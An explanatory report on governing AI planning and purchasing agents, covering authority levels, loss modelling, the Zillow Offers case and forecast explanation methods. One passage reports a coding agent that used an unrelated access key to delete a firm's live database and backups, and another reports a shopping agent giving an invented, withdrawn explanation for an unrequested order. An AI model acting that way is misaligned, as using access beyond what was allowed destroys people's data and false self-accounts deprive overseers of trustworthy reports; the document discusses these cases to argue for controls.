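# Explanations, limits and assurance for AI planning systems in high-stakes business decisions

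## What an AI planning system does and what trusting it means

An AI planning system is software that forecasts what a business will need, computes a plan from the forecast, and recommends or carries out the planned actions, such as buying parts or scheduling a production line. Companies have used forecasting and optimisation software for decades. Agents are newer. An agent is a language model that chooses steps towards a goal and acts through other software. According to Deloitte's *The agentic supply chain*, the planning and accounting platforms that companies already own now include agents as a standard feature. Deloitte earns fees from companies that adopt such tools, so its report is better evidence that agents are on sale than that they work.

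With the older software, a person read the recommendation and acted on it. An agent can send the order to the supplier itself, so the company also has to set the system's authority, meaning what it may do without a person deciding.

Take an imaginary manufacturer whose planning system proposes 5,000 purchase orders a month, worth 40 million euros in all.

| Order size | Orders a month | Average value | Total value | Share of orders | Share of value |
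|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4,000 | €2,000 | €8.0 million | 80% | 20% |
| Medium | 900 | €15,000 | €13.5 million | 18% | 34% |
| Large | 100 | €185,000 | €18.5 million | 2% | 46% |

Spending three minutes reading each order would take 250 hours a month, which is roughly why the manufacturer wants the system to do more than advise. But 100 of the orders account for nearly half the money, and a person could read those in an afternoon.

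### The three parts and how each goes wrong

*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's cloud business uses an optimiser and a language model together to keep its data centres supplied with servers. Requests from internal business groups are compiled into a demand plan covering the next year or so. The optimiser turns this into a fulfilment plan, which fixes the supplier, the delivery date and the position in the data centre for each group of servers. When a planner asks what it would cost to deliver a week earlier, the language model translates the question into a small change in the mathematical code, the optimiser recalculates the plan, and the language model puts the result into plain sentences.

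The agent at JD.com, the Chinese online retailer, performs a wider range of tasks. *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for the computer department's November sales plan. The agent classifies the request, splits it into tasks, writes the database queries, calls forecasting functions that the company had already validated, and revises its task list after each step until it has a plan. If a company gives an agent like this permission to write to its purchasing system, it can also place the orders.

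The expensive fault in a forecast is bias, a consistent error in one direction. If the manufacturer's forecast runs 5 percent too high and orders rise by the same proportion, the company buys 2 million euros more than it needs each month. The excess on the average small order is 100 euros, which no buyer would notice.

A sound method can still produce biased estimates. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared a standard ordering formula with language models on 1,320 simulated ordering problems, 600 of them built from the sales records of the clothing chain H&M. The formula estimates demand from all past periods, so its estimate lags when demand changes. In one problem, average demand doubles from 100 units to 200 after 20 periods on record. Five periods later, a plain average of the whole record would still be about 120. When a language model supplied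 the forecast and the formula used it to calculate the order, the score on rising trends went from 0.63 to 0.79, where 1 means selling every unit demanded with no stock left over. On steady demand, the score fell slightly, from 0.80 to 0.78. Language models sometimes see patterns in random variation. In one run, the model described a random drop, from an average of 116 units to 79, as demand settling after an earlier spike.

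An **optimiser** searches for the plan that scores best on an objective, such as lowest cost, while respecting constraints, such as a factory's capacity. It solves the problem as someone has described it, and faults usually come from mistakes in that description.

One wrong number can make the objective wrong. In the problems that Baek and colleagues set, the right balance between running out and overstocking depends on the ratio *p*/(*p* + *h*), where *p* is the profit on a unit sold and *h* is the cost of holding an unsold unit for one period. A higher ratio means holding more stock. If *p* and *h* are both 4 euros, the ratio is 0.5. If someone in finance leaves out warehouse rent and enters *h* as 1 euro, the ratio becomes 0.8, and the optimiser will overstock even though its arithmetic is correct.

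A wrong constraint or a wrong assumption about supply does similar damage. The formula sets a target level of stock and subtracts what is already on its way from suppliers, but it counts a lost shipment as still on its way. If the target is 500 units and a shipment of 500 has gone missing, the formula recommends ordering nothing even though the shelf is empty. When delivery times varied and each order had a one in four chance of never arriving, the formula scored 0.15, while a language model that was given the formula's recommendation and could depart from it scored 0.39.

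An agent can misread what a person wants. Simchi-Levi and colleagues give the example "Can we utilize factory F better?", where "better" might mean cheaper, more productive or more evenly loaded. Each reading leads to a different plan, so the planner may get a correct answer to a question they did not ask. Microsoft's tool was about 90 percent accurate in deployment, after tests that included ungrammatical and unusual questions. A more ambitious use is to have the language model write the whole mathematical model from a description, but Simchi-Levi and colleagues say the tools to validate the result do not yet exist.

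When an agent makes the final decision on quantities, orders can also become less responsive to costs. As the ratio above rose from 0.5 to 0.95, the share of periods with stock left over rose from 47 to 60 percent under the formula, which is the right direction. The language model working alone overstocked more or less regardless of what overstocking cost, and its share rose only from 74 to 76 percent. The literature review in *OptiRepair* (2026) cites related findings that ChatGPT adjusted its orders toward the latest demand figure in one-off ordering problems, and that agents in a simulated supply chain produced severe swings in orders from one tier to the next. The figures from Baek and colleagues are for Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since surpassed it, so the size of these errors will have changed, and a company would have to measure them again on the model it uses.

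And an agent can do something that nobody authorised. A forecast or an optimiser cannot fail in this way, because neither acts on anything.

Any of these faults can reach the manufacturer's buyer as an order that is too large. The buyer can't tell from the order quantity whether the forecast was too high, someone mistyped a holding cost or the agent misinterpreted an email.

### Trust and trustworthiness

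People often ask whether they can trust an AI planning system, but this question conflates trust with trustworthiness. Trust is a user's attitude, while trustworthiness is the property of the system that would justify it. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), following the researchers Lee and See, defines trust as a user's willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of an automated system when the outcome is uncertain. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) also distinguishes trust from trustworthiness.

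Trust and trustworthiness need to be measured separately. Suppose the manufacturer surveys its buyers and they rate the planning system nine out of ten. The score measures the buyers' opinion of the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that users' perceptions can be an inaccurate measure, since users may misjudge how trustworthy the system is. The finance chief would learn more from a list of last year's orders with the errors marked.

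Users overtrust a system when they have more confidence in it than it deserves, and undertrust it when they reject it even though it is reliable. Lee and See called trust calibrated when a user's confidence matches what the system can and cannot do.

Calibrating trust is hard because a system's trustworthiness depends on conditions. In the simulations by Baek and colleagues, the ordering formula was the best of the four methods on steady demand and the worst when shipments went missing. A buyer who had watched it perform well for two years would have good reason to rely on it until a supplier's deliveries started to fail. So how far the manufacturer can trust its system may differ between small repeat orders from a dependable supplier and a large order in an unsettled market. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) argues that nobody can establish the trustworthiness of code-writing agents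 once and for all, and the same must hold for a purchasing system whose suppliers and demand keep changing.

### Explanation, control and assurance

Vendors tend to use "trust" to describe several different things they offer. An explanation is an account of why the system made a recommendation, given to someone who has to use, check or contest it. A control is a human or automatic procedure that prevents, detects or corrects errors. Assurance is evidence, checked by someone other than the builder, that the system and its controls work as claimed. A company can have any one of these without the other two.

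PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, had no control that stopped its AI coding agent from deleting live data, though the agent gave an explanation afterwards. On 24 April 2026 the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem while working in a test environment. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, which draws on the founder's account, reports that the agent found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a block of storage at Railway, the firm's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live customer database and its backups. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked what had happened, the agent produced a fluent list of the rules it had broken, including "I guessed instead of verifying."

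This explanation was clear and may even have been accurate, but it came after the database had been deleted. PocketOS had written safety rules into the agent's instructions, but by Crane's account nothing in the infrastructure required confirmation or restricted what the key could do. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* quotes him as writing, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." The newspaper reported a partial backup with significant gaps, while Railway told Live Science that it had restored the data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written incident summary, puts the outage at 30 hours. Although this was a coding agent rather than a planning agent, a purchasing agent with an unrestricted key to the order system would pose the same kind of risk.

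The opposite case is a control without an explanation. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports that a shopping agent bought 72 eggs for Matt Smith, an investor whose list had no eggs on it. According to the agent, Smith had checked out the cart himself, so he had a chance to stop the purchase. When he asked for a reason, the agent said it could find none. It then suggested it had misread a line on the list, but withdrew that explanation when Smith pointed out that there was no such line. The source is a screenshot on social media, and the sum is trivial. Still, Smith could return the eggs but couldn't tell whether the next order would have the same fault.

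The gap costs more in a warehouse. A spending limit is a good control, but it would not block the formula's order of zero. Only someone who can see the 500 missing units behind that zero can correct it.

Of explanation, limits and assurance, assurance is the one that companies most easily believe they already have. JD.com's agent offers explanation, since it returns reports with the evidence attached, and it does its analysis in single steps that a person can check. Qi and colleagues say that it cut weekly data processing and analysis time by about 40 percent and raised the rate at which the company could fill demand from stock by 2 to 3 percent. Five of the paper's eight authors work for JD.com. The figures may well be right, but a manufacturer considering a similar system has only the builder's claims to rely on. Deloitte cites Walmart's 5 percent revenue growth on 2.6 percent inventory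 growth as an outcome that a finance chief can audit. An auditor could confirm both percentages, but that would not show that the agents caused them.

Good assurance would not make explanations and limits unnecessary either. Even if an independent examiner confirmed Microsoft's figure of 90 percent, a planner would still not know whether the answer on her screen was in the other 10 percent. To find out, she needs an explanation of how the system read her question. If she misses the error, a limit has to stop it from turning into a shipment.

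*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* argues more generally that if nobody understands a perfectly safe system, people will either accept it blindly or reject it outright, and that communicating about an unsafe system produces unjustified confidence. The argument is conceptual rather than empirical, but the PocketOS case fits it, since Crane stressed that he had been running the best model on the market with explicit safety rules.

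### Who answers for the order

Somebody at the manufacturer signs for the 40 million euros. If a 185,000 euro order turns out to be for parts nobody needs, the board will ask that person why. The auditor may ask too, as may the supervisory authority if the business is regulated.

Gary Christian, the finance chief of ketteQ, argues that "the agent decided" is no defence when millions in revenue, stock or customer commitments are at stake. He says choices between service and margin, or between growth and risk, are business decisions that need a human owner, and that unchecked autonomy moves risk to where people may not see it. ketteQ sells supply chain planning software, and his article ends by recommending it as the kind that keeps people accountable. The company's product page advertises agents that act within limits people set, without waiting for manual intervention. These claims are compatible,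 but a buyer should ask which actions the agents take without waiting.

Christian gives no case in which a board or an auditor rejected the excuse, but his argument does not really depend on one. A company cannot discipline software or recover money from it, so whoever gave the software its authority remains accountable. TRAIBER.NRW's *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide from a publicly funded German project for smaller firms, makes a similar point about legal liability, stating that a company is, as a rule, fully liable for its use of AI.

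The accountable person faces different kinds of questions. A board member who asks why the company bought the parts wants an explanation. Someone who asks why nobody stopped the order is asking about controls, and an auditor who asks how management knew those controls worked is asking for assurance. The planning manager has to arrange for the explanation, controls and assurance before the order goes out, because an account produced afterwards may be of as little use as the one about the eggs.

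The manager can at least say that a person read and agreed with each of the 100 large orders, but nobody can say that of the 4,000 small ones if the system places them itself. Someone must still be accountable for the 8 million euros, and that person will have to defend the decision to let the system buy without approval.

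## Deciding how much authority each decision can be given

One planning system might reorder screws, commit the company to a supplier and move cash, so the company has to set the system's authority separately for each kind of decision. If the system may place small orders on its own but not large ones, whoever is accountable for the small orders has to show why. Five levels of authority cover most of the choices.

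| Level | What the system does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Reports facts and forecasts, such as stock falling below target | Works out what to do and does it |
| Recommends | Proposes a specific action, such as ordering 500 units | Decides, and places the order |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the order and sends it once someone approves | Approves, changes or rejects each order |
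| Acts within limits | Sends orders that meet set conditions and refers the rest | Sets the conditions, handles the exceptions, can stop the system |
| Acts freely | Sends any order it computes | Looks at the results afterwards |

Moving a system from recommending orders to placing them after approval adds a risk, even though a person still makes each decision. The system now has access to the ordering software, so a badly set permission could let it place an order that nobody approved. At the next level, the system can place orders within set limits without approval. Those orders keep going out when nobody is paying attention, such as when the approver is on holiday, while orders that need approval wait.

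Letting a system act freely suits very few planning tasks. A company might let it rerun its forecasts every night without restriction, since a bad forecast does no damage until a person or system acts on it.

### Naming an owner first

Finance executives disagree about who is to blame when an AI system causes a loss. In *AI and Trust* (2026), a survey of finance professionals by the software vendor Medius, 28 percent blamed the technology team that implemented the system, 27 percent the finance leader who approved its use, and 27 percent the individual who acted on the recommendation. The vendor's summary gives no sample size, and Medius benefits if finance teams worry about governance. The one-point difference is meaningless, but fewer than a third of respondents chose any one answer. At the manufacturer, the three candidates would be the IT manager, the finance chief and the buyer, and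 each could honestly believe that one of the others was watching the orders.

That is a reason to name the owner before choosing the level. In the same survey, 90 percent said they keep a threshold above which a person must approve, but 46 percent said their thresholds were "understood but not formally documented". If nobody wrote the threshold down, it will be hard to establish after a loss what it was or who set it. ICAEW's *Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks?* (2026) reports that British regulators' joint forum on digital regulation lists fragmented accountability among seven areas that firms using agents should look at.

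The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) examined this question in *The Agentic Shift*, published in December 2026. Umesh (2026), in *Reliability and control risks hold back AI agents in finance, ACCA finds*, says that ACCA held interviews and roundtables with finance leaders, auditors, fraud examiners, technologists, software vendors and educators in Britain, the United States, Europe and China. The study therefore reports experience and opinion, and does not measure how often agents fail. Participants traced breakdowns to agents that had no digital identity of their own or worked under ambiguous authority. Software can then follow its instructions exactly and still cause a serious breach of control. Suppose the manufacturer tells an agent to clear overdue invoices and lets it log in as the finance chief. The agent could release payments that no clerk would be allowed to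 release, and the records would show the finance chief's name.

ACCA recommends ordinary governance, giving each agent limits, a separate identity and a named human owner. An interviewee in INTHEBLACK, the magazine of the accounting body CPA Australia, would add a permitted purpose, a financial limit, a list of approved tools, an expiry date and a way to revoke the authority. Companies already record similar terms when they let a junior manager sign contracts.

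The owner should be someone who can judge the decision and can lower the system's authority without asking anyone else. For small orders at the manufacturer, that is probably the purchasing manager. The IT manager could switch the system off but would not know whether 5,000 brackets is too many.

### What to ask about a decision

Once the company has named an owner for a decision, it needs to know how much it could lose, whether it can undo the action, how soon an error would show, what a check costs, and whether one fault could spoil many decisions at once.

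The value of an order is a poor guide to the most a manufacturer could lose from a wrong decision. If the system buys 2,000 euros' worth of the wrong part, the manufacturer loses at most that amount on the part itself. But a production line may stop if the system fails to order a 3-euro seal, and no spending limit would prevent that.

An action can usually be undone only before a deadline. A supplier might accept a cancellation by email for five days and charge the full price afterwards. If the manufacturer only discovers errors when the goods arrive three weeks later, it is too late to cancel. So the company should compare how long it has to reverse a decision with how long it takes to notice that the decision was wrong.

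Checking can take more work than it first appears. According to Umesh, ACCA found that agents often complete large parts of an assignment accurately, but that in accounting "mostly correct" is still wrong. A reviewer who knows that one line in a hundred is wrong, but not which one, has to read all hundred. Some outputs are much easier to check than others. Comparing an invoice with a purchase order takes a minute, while testing a twelve-month demand forecast may take a week and still leave doubt.

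Companies seem to have started with the easier work. The early uses in ACCA's study include investigating fluctuations, evaluating anomalies and finding precedents, all of which produce results a person can read before any money moves. IDC's *The Emerging Economics of Agentic AI in the Finance Function*, a research brief on the site of the software vendor Sage, finds that adoption is concentrated in repetitive, rule-based work that people can review, such as paying suppliers and reconciling accounts. Neither study shows that companies do better by starting there. But people find errors quickly in frequent, reviewable work, so a company learns sooner whether it has given the system too much authority.

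### Expected loss and common-cause loss

Suppose that 1 percent of the manufacturer's 5,000 monthly orders are wrong, and that each wrong order loses 30 percent of its value. The average order is worth 8,000 euros, so the expected loss is

50 wrong orders × €8,000 × 30% = €120,000 a month.

If the errors are independent, so that one wrong order makes no other more likely, the company can budget for them. The number of wrong orders will fall between about 36 and 64 in nineteen months out of twenty. In an average month, 40 small orders go wrong and lose 24,000 euros in total, 9 medium ones lose 40,500 euros, and one large one loses 55,500 euros. Nearly half of the expected loss comes from the 100 large orders.

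Now suppose that individual orders are always right, but that each month there is a 1 percent chance of a common-cause error, one fault that makes many decisions wrong at once. Someone might load a table that records boxes as single units, so that every order is too large. If the fault spoils the whole 40 million euros, the expected loss is

1% × €40 million × 30% = €120,000 a month.

The average losses are the same, but in this case the company loses nothing in most months and then 12 million euros in one. Independent errors would take a hundred months to cause the same loss.

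A good track record gives little warning of this. If the risk of an incident is 1 percent each month, the manufacturer has a 79 percent chance of getting through two years without one, and someone would probably then propose giving the system more authority. Over five years, the chance of at least one incident is about 45 percent.

Reading orders one at a time also doesn't help much, because a forecast that runs slightly too high makes no single order look wrong. KPMG warns that agents may also rely on each other's flawed output, because checking another agent's work can fall outside their task, and that one agent's error could spread through connected systems. At the manufacturer, the same demand forecast may feed purchasing, staffing and the cash plan. If it is too high, the company buys too many parts, schedules too many people to assemble them and borrows to pay for both.

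When deciding how much authority to give the system, the company should therefore treat the 4,000 small orders as one decision worth 8 million euros. A single wrong order loses only 600 euros, but a fault in all of them loses 2.4 million.

How much of that the company loses depends on how soon someone notices the fault. Suppose the board will accept no more than 1 million euros of damage from any one fault. With 20 working days in a month, the small orders come to 400,000 euros a day, so a fault in all of them loses 120,000 euros a day and passes the board's limit on the ninth day. If the system placed every order, the loss would be 600,000 euros a day and would pass the limit on the second day. The manufacturer could therefore let the system place small orders if it is confident of spotting a shared fault within a week, but it would need to spot one almost immediately to let the system place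 every order. A cap on total spending would limit the damage even if nobody noticed the fault.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, the American property website, suffered a loss of this kind in 2021. Its Zillow Offers business bought homes directly from sellers and resold them, so each purchase depended on a forecast of the home's resale price. Fortune (2022) says the venture began with small pilot programmes. Michigan Public (2021) reports that in the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032.

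On 2 November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by about 304 million dollars because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow, 2021). It expected to lose another 240 to 265 million dollars in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet finished buying. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

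The write-down was about 31,000 dollars for each home bought that quarter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) cites a Bloomberg report that Zillow was offering investors about 7,000 homes for roughly 2.8 billion dollars. That is about 400,000 dollars each, so the typical overpayment was around 8 percent. Someone reviewing a single purchase might easily have accepted a price 8 percent too high.

Independent errors could hardly have produced this $304 million write-down, which would require most of the errors to be in the same direction. Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, reports a median error of 7.26 percent in its published estimates for homes not on the market. Those estimates are not necessarily the prices Zillow paid, but they indicate the scale of the errors. If each of 9,680 valuations had been off by that much in either direction at random, overpayments and bargains would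 have nearly cancelled out, leaving an average error of about a tenth of 1 percent. On purchases of some $3.9 billion, that is about $4 million.

A shift in the market that the forecasts missed would do that. So would the sellers' freedom to refuse, since owners could turn down low offers and had good reason to accept high ones. RealTrends (2021) reports that Barton told investors Zillow's return on each home had swung by about 12 percentage points between the second quarter and the fourth, when it expected a loss of 5 to 7 percent. That implies a return of around 6 percent in the second quarter.

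The forecasting error also took time to show. Zillow learned what a home was worth when it sold it, and it was buying three homes for every one it sold. The company attributed its lower-than-expected sales revenue mainly to a lack of capacity to renovate and resell homes. That shortage delayed the evidence about prices while Zillow kept buying homes it could not return to their previous owners.

Zillow's inventory losses in the fourth quarter were lower than the company had expected. Even so, Grice (2022) reports that the segment containing Zillow Offers lost 881 million dollars for the year, on revenue of about 6 billion. Fortune describes the housing market at the time as one of the hottest in the country's history, so a general collapse in house prices does not explain the loss.

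Zillow did not say in its announcement how far software, rather than managers, set the pace of buying. The case is therefore weak evidence about autonomous systems, but good evidence about using forecasts to buy at scale. The authority to decide what to offer for one house should be separate from the authority to own thousands of unsold houses, even when both decisions rest on the same forecast.

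### Four decisions at the manufacturer

Here is how the questions might sort four decisions at the imaginary manufacturer.

| Question | Small reorder | Large supplier commitment | Payment to a supplier | Weekly staff schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst single loss | €2,000, or a stopped line if a part runs out | €185,000 or more | The whole payment | Lost output, and hardship for staff |
| Can the company undo it? | Usually, until the goods ship | At a price, once the supplier starts work | Often not | Not once people have worked the shift |
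| When does an error show? | At delivery or the next stock count | Often months later | Perhaps when the real supplier complains | When staff see the schedule |
| What does a check cost? | 3 minutes, but 200 hours a month for all of them | An hour or two | A few minutes | Half an hour |
| What could spoil many at once? | Forecast, stock records | Forecast | Supplier records | Forecast, staff records |
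| Who answers for it? | Purchasing manager | Finance chief | Treasurer | Plant manager |
| Level | Acts within limits | Recommends | Acts after approval | Acts after approval |

The system can place the small reorder without approval because it is cheap and usually reversible, but either can change. If a dependable supplier starts losing shipments, the purchasing manager should require approval for that supplier's orders again until deliveries recover.

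A new supplier commitment stays at the recommending level because people still have to negotiate it, and what the company learns in the negotiation may change the plan. A large order under an already negotiated contract could move up to acting after approval. Requiring approval is worthwhile because an hour of a manager's time costs very little compared with a loss of 55,500 euros.

Decisions about cash need to be divided further, by where the money goes. If the system moves money between two of the company's own accounts, the treasurer can usually move it back, and limits may be enough. A payment to an outside account may become unrecoverable within seconds. INTHEBLACK's interviewee would have a named person approve any action that is material, irreversible or directed outside the firm, and a supplier payment can be all three. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more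 likely to report greater savings* (2026), a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, 21 percent said that their organisations already let agents initiate financial transactions, though possibly only with approval.

The manufacturer has reason to limit the system's authority over the staff schedule, even though a bad schedule costs little money and people spot the problems as soon as they read it. Someone who has worked a night shift by mistake cannot get the night back, and the plant manager may know that a worker has a sick child, which no database records. The system could still arrange swaps that both workers have agreed to, within limits, since the people affected have already checked them.

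### What it costs to withhold authority

Requiring people to approve every small order also costs money. Reading all 4,000 orders takes 200 hours a month, or 10,000 euros at 50 euros an hour. If approval makes one order in fifty late, and each late order costs 400 euros in express shipping, the manufacturer pays another 32,000 euros. Approval would then cost 42,000 euros a month. It could save at most the 24,000 euros that independent errors in small orders cost each month, and only if the readers caught every error.

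Common-cause faults in those orders add another 24,000 euros a month in expected losses (1 percent of 2.4 million). If approvers reliably caught these too, approval would save 48,000 euros a month and just about justify its cost. But people reading orders one at a time are unlikely to catch them, so the manufacturer would do better to let the system place the small orders and spend some of the saving on monitoring the totals. Approval is worthwhile for the large orders, where three minutes per order costs 250 euros a month against an expected loss of 55,500 euros.

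The company should decide how large a loss it can bear before doing these calculations. The manufacturer first rules out any level of authority that could lead to a loss above the board's limit of 1 million euros, then picks the cheapest remaining level. If it compared only averages, it would treat a steady loss of 120,000 euros a month and a rare loss of 12 million euros as equally acceptable, even though the rare loss might put it out of business.

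Zillow shows how hard it can be to limit purchases while they are profitable. A manager who had slowed buying in the second quarter of 2021 would have given up a return of around 6 percent on every home not bought, and for a few months the decision would have looked like a mistake. Because a limit always looks wasteful until it prevents a loss, it is better to work out its cost beforehand and accept that cost in order to avoid the larger loss.

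Caution reduces the benefit of AI partly because people must check work the system has already done. IDC estimates that explanation-related work absorbs about a quarter of the productivity gains from AI in finance. A company can reduce this loss by making errors easier to find and undo, which may also let it grant more authority safely. In EY's survey, 54 percent of organisations that could monitor most of their agents, detect errors and recover from them trusted agents with financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33 percent of the others. EY notes that this is a correlation. The better-equipped group was only 6 percent of the sample, about 105 organisations, and EY sells advice on such controls.

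Authority can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. An opinion article in CFO Magazine describes an agent that starts by preparing accounting entries and then posts the small ones. Someone raises the threshold, the agent begins resolving exceptions, and eventually it does part of a finance manager's job without the challenge a manager would face. The article gives no real case, but the same thing could happen at the manufacturer. If the limit for small orders rose from 5,000 to 20,000 euros to clear a backlog before Christmas, many medium orders would go out unread, each worth more than seven times as much as a small one. An expiry date on the authority would force the purchasing manager to decide in January whether to keep the higher limit.

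## Explaining a forecast and an optimised plan

The manufacturer's planning system is allowed to recommend large supplier commitments but not to make them. A manager has to accept or reject each one, and needs to know why the system proposed it. Other people will later ask different questions about the same order, and an answer that satisfies one of them may be useless to another.

### Who needs which explanation

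Take a recommendation to buy 185,000 euros' worth of motors from one supplier.

| Who asks | Question | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Is this order right? | The stock, demand and delivery figures behind it, and what a smaller order would cost |
| Finance chief | What drives the total? | How much of the rise in spending comes from demand, from prices and from anything else |
| Auditor | Did the approved method run? | The software version, data and limits, so that the auditor can run it again |
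| Supplier who lost the order | Why me, and what would change it? | A change in the offer that would have won |

The planner has to judge one order, probably today, and may know something that isn't in the system's data, for example that a big customer is about to cancel. She needs figures she can compare with what she knows. The finance chief can't read 5,000 orders and needs amounts that add up to the change in the total.

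The quality of the order has little bearing on the auditor's question. If someone switched off the minimum-stock rule without permission, the auditor has a finding even if the order turned out well.

The losing supplier needs a **counterfactual explanation**, which describes what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. "We would have chosen you if you could deliver in 12 days instead of 15" is helpful because the supplier may be able to deliver faster. But the company has to be careful not to reveal the rival's quote, as it would by telling the supplier that any price below 4 euros would have won. An employee who keeps getting night shifts might learn that only two people are certified for the press, and that training a third would cut her nights from every second week to every third. In some cases the law also gives the affected person a right to an explanation.

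Planning software often chooses steps by estimating how far each one leaves it from the goal, but Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) point out in *Explainable Planning* that such estimates are the wrong terms for explaining a plan to a person. The same question can also need different explanations depending on the context, as an example cited in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) shows. "Why are we buying motors in March?" could come from a buyer who thinks March is too early, or from a trainee who doesn't know how long motors take to arrive.

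### Dividing up a forecast

The finance chief sees that next week's forecast for one product is 1,300 units instead of the usual 1,000. The company is running a promotion and cutting the price in the same week. The forecasting model gives these figures:

| Promotion | Price cut | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1,000 |
| Yes | No | 1,150 |
| No | Yes | 1,050 |
| Yes | Yes | 1,300 |

The promotion alone adds 150 units and the price cut alone adds 50, which leaves 100 units that appear only when the company does both. Accountants get the same kind of leftover when they split a change in revenue into price and volume effects.

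**Shapley attribution** divides the increase in the forecast among the inputs, using a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a joint gain among players. The rule adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each input's contribution. The promotion adds 150 units when it comes first and 250 when it follows the price cut (raising the forecast from 1,050 to 1,300), so it gets the average, 200. The price cut adds 50 when it comes first and 150 when it comes second, so it gets 100.

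For any number of inputs *n*, the share of input *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* is a group of inputs that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the group, and *v*(*S*) is the forecast when only that group is switched on. The sum runs over all such groups, including the empty one. The first bracket is the fraction of orderings in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs it is always one half, so the promotion's share is

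½ × (1,150 − 1,000) + ½ × (1,300 − 1,050) = 200.

The shares always add up to the whole difference, here 300 units. The finance chief can also add them across products to find how much of next month's total comes from promotions. Fellahi (2026), in *pyoptexplain*, counts the Shapley value and SHAP, a popular method built on it, among the central tools for explaining machine learning. The number of input combinations grows quickly, passing a million with twenty inputs, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample of them.

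### What the shares leave out

Cancelling the price cut would lower the forecast from 1,300 to 1,150, a loss of 150 units, although its share is only 100. Cancelling the promotion would lower it by 250, although its share is 200. People tend to misread a share as the effect of cancelling, so a manager deciding whether to go ahead with the price cut should ask for the forecast without it.

The shares also depend on the starting point. If the promotion is already running and the finance chief compares next week with this one, the baseline is 1,150, and the price cut gets credit for the whole increase of 150. The shares are not evidence that the forecast is right, because they would still add up to 300 if the company sold 900 units.

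The shares describe the model's arithmetic, so they don't establish causes either. If the company has always run its promotions just before Christmas, the model may have learned to credit promotions with sales that came mostly from the season. The finance chief would read "promotion: 200 units" and pay for another promotion in February. To find out what a promotion does, the company could run one in a randomly chosen half of its sales regions and compare their sales with the rest.

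Inputs that move together distort the shares further. Suppose the company has always run price cuts and promotions together. Its records then contain only ordinary weeks, with sales of about 1,000, and weeks with both, with sales of about 1,300. The figures of 1,150 and 1,050 are guesses about weeks with just one of the two, which never happened. Another model might leave out price and fit the records just as well, and all 300 extra units would then be attributed to the promotion.

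The software also needs a rule for the inputs it leaves out. It can set a missing input to its baseline value, so that "promotion only" means a promotion at the normal price. Or it can fill in the value that usually accompanies the inputs it has. Because promotions have always come with a price cut, "promotion only" and "price cut only" then each mean a week with both. Whichever input is added first is credited with 300 units and the other with none, so each averages 150.

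| How the software gets the shares | Promotion alone | Price cut alone | Promotion's share | Price cut's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, missing inputs at baseline | 1,150 | 1,050 | 200 | 100 |
| Model that ignores price, missing inputs at baseline | 1,300 | 1,000 | 300 | 0 |
| Either model, missing inputs filled from past weeks | 1,300 | 1,300 | 150 | 150 |

Filling in values from past weeks avoids made-up weeks, but it can credit an input that the model never uses. Using the baseline avoids crediting unused inputs but relies on forecasts for situations nobody has seen. A vendor should be able to say which rule its software follows. In all three rows, the promotion and the price cut together account for 300 units, so when two inputs have always moved together, reporting their combined effect is safer than splitting it.

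### A plan small enough to check by hand

The quantities in a plan depend on each other because making more of one product leaves less time to make another. Shares of a total don't show this trade-off.

Suppose a workshop at the manufacturer makes products A and B. Each A earns 40 euros and takes two machine hours and one labour hour. Each B earns 30 euros and takes one hour of each. The workshop has 100 machine hours and 80 labour hours:

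maximise 40A + 30B
subject to 2A + B ≤ 100 (machine hours)
and A + B ≤ 80 (labour hours), with neither A nor B below zero.

This is a **linear programme**, so called because profit and resource use rise in proportion to the quantities. If such a problem has a best plan, at least one best plan lies at a corner, where enough limits meet to fix the quantities. This problem has three corners besides the one where nothing is made.

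| Plan | Machine hours used | Labour hours used | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of B | 80 | 80 | €2,400 |
| 20 of A and 60 of B | 100 | 80 | €2,600 |
| 50 of A | 100 | 50 | €2,000 |

The best plan is to make 20 units of A and 60 of B, which uses up both resources. A earns more per unit than B but less per machine hour, at 20 euros compared with 30.

The finance chief may want to know which resource limits profit. A **shadow price** is the amount by which the best possible profit rises with one more unit of a resource. With 101 machine hours, the workshop can make 21 of A and 59 of B. The extra A adds 40 euros and the lost B takes away 30, so a machine hour is worth 10 euros. With 81 labour hours, it can make 19 of A and 62 of B. The lost A takes away 40 euros and the two extra B add 60, so a labour hour is worth 20 euros. As a check, 100 × 10 + 80 × 20 = 2,600 euros, the whole profit.

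These prices can help the company decide on overtime. If the profits of 40 and 30 euros already allow for normal wages, the company can pay up to 20 euros above the normal wage for an extra hour of labour.

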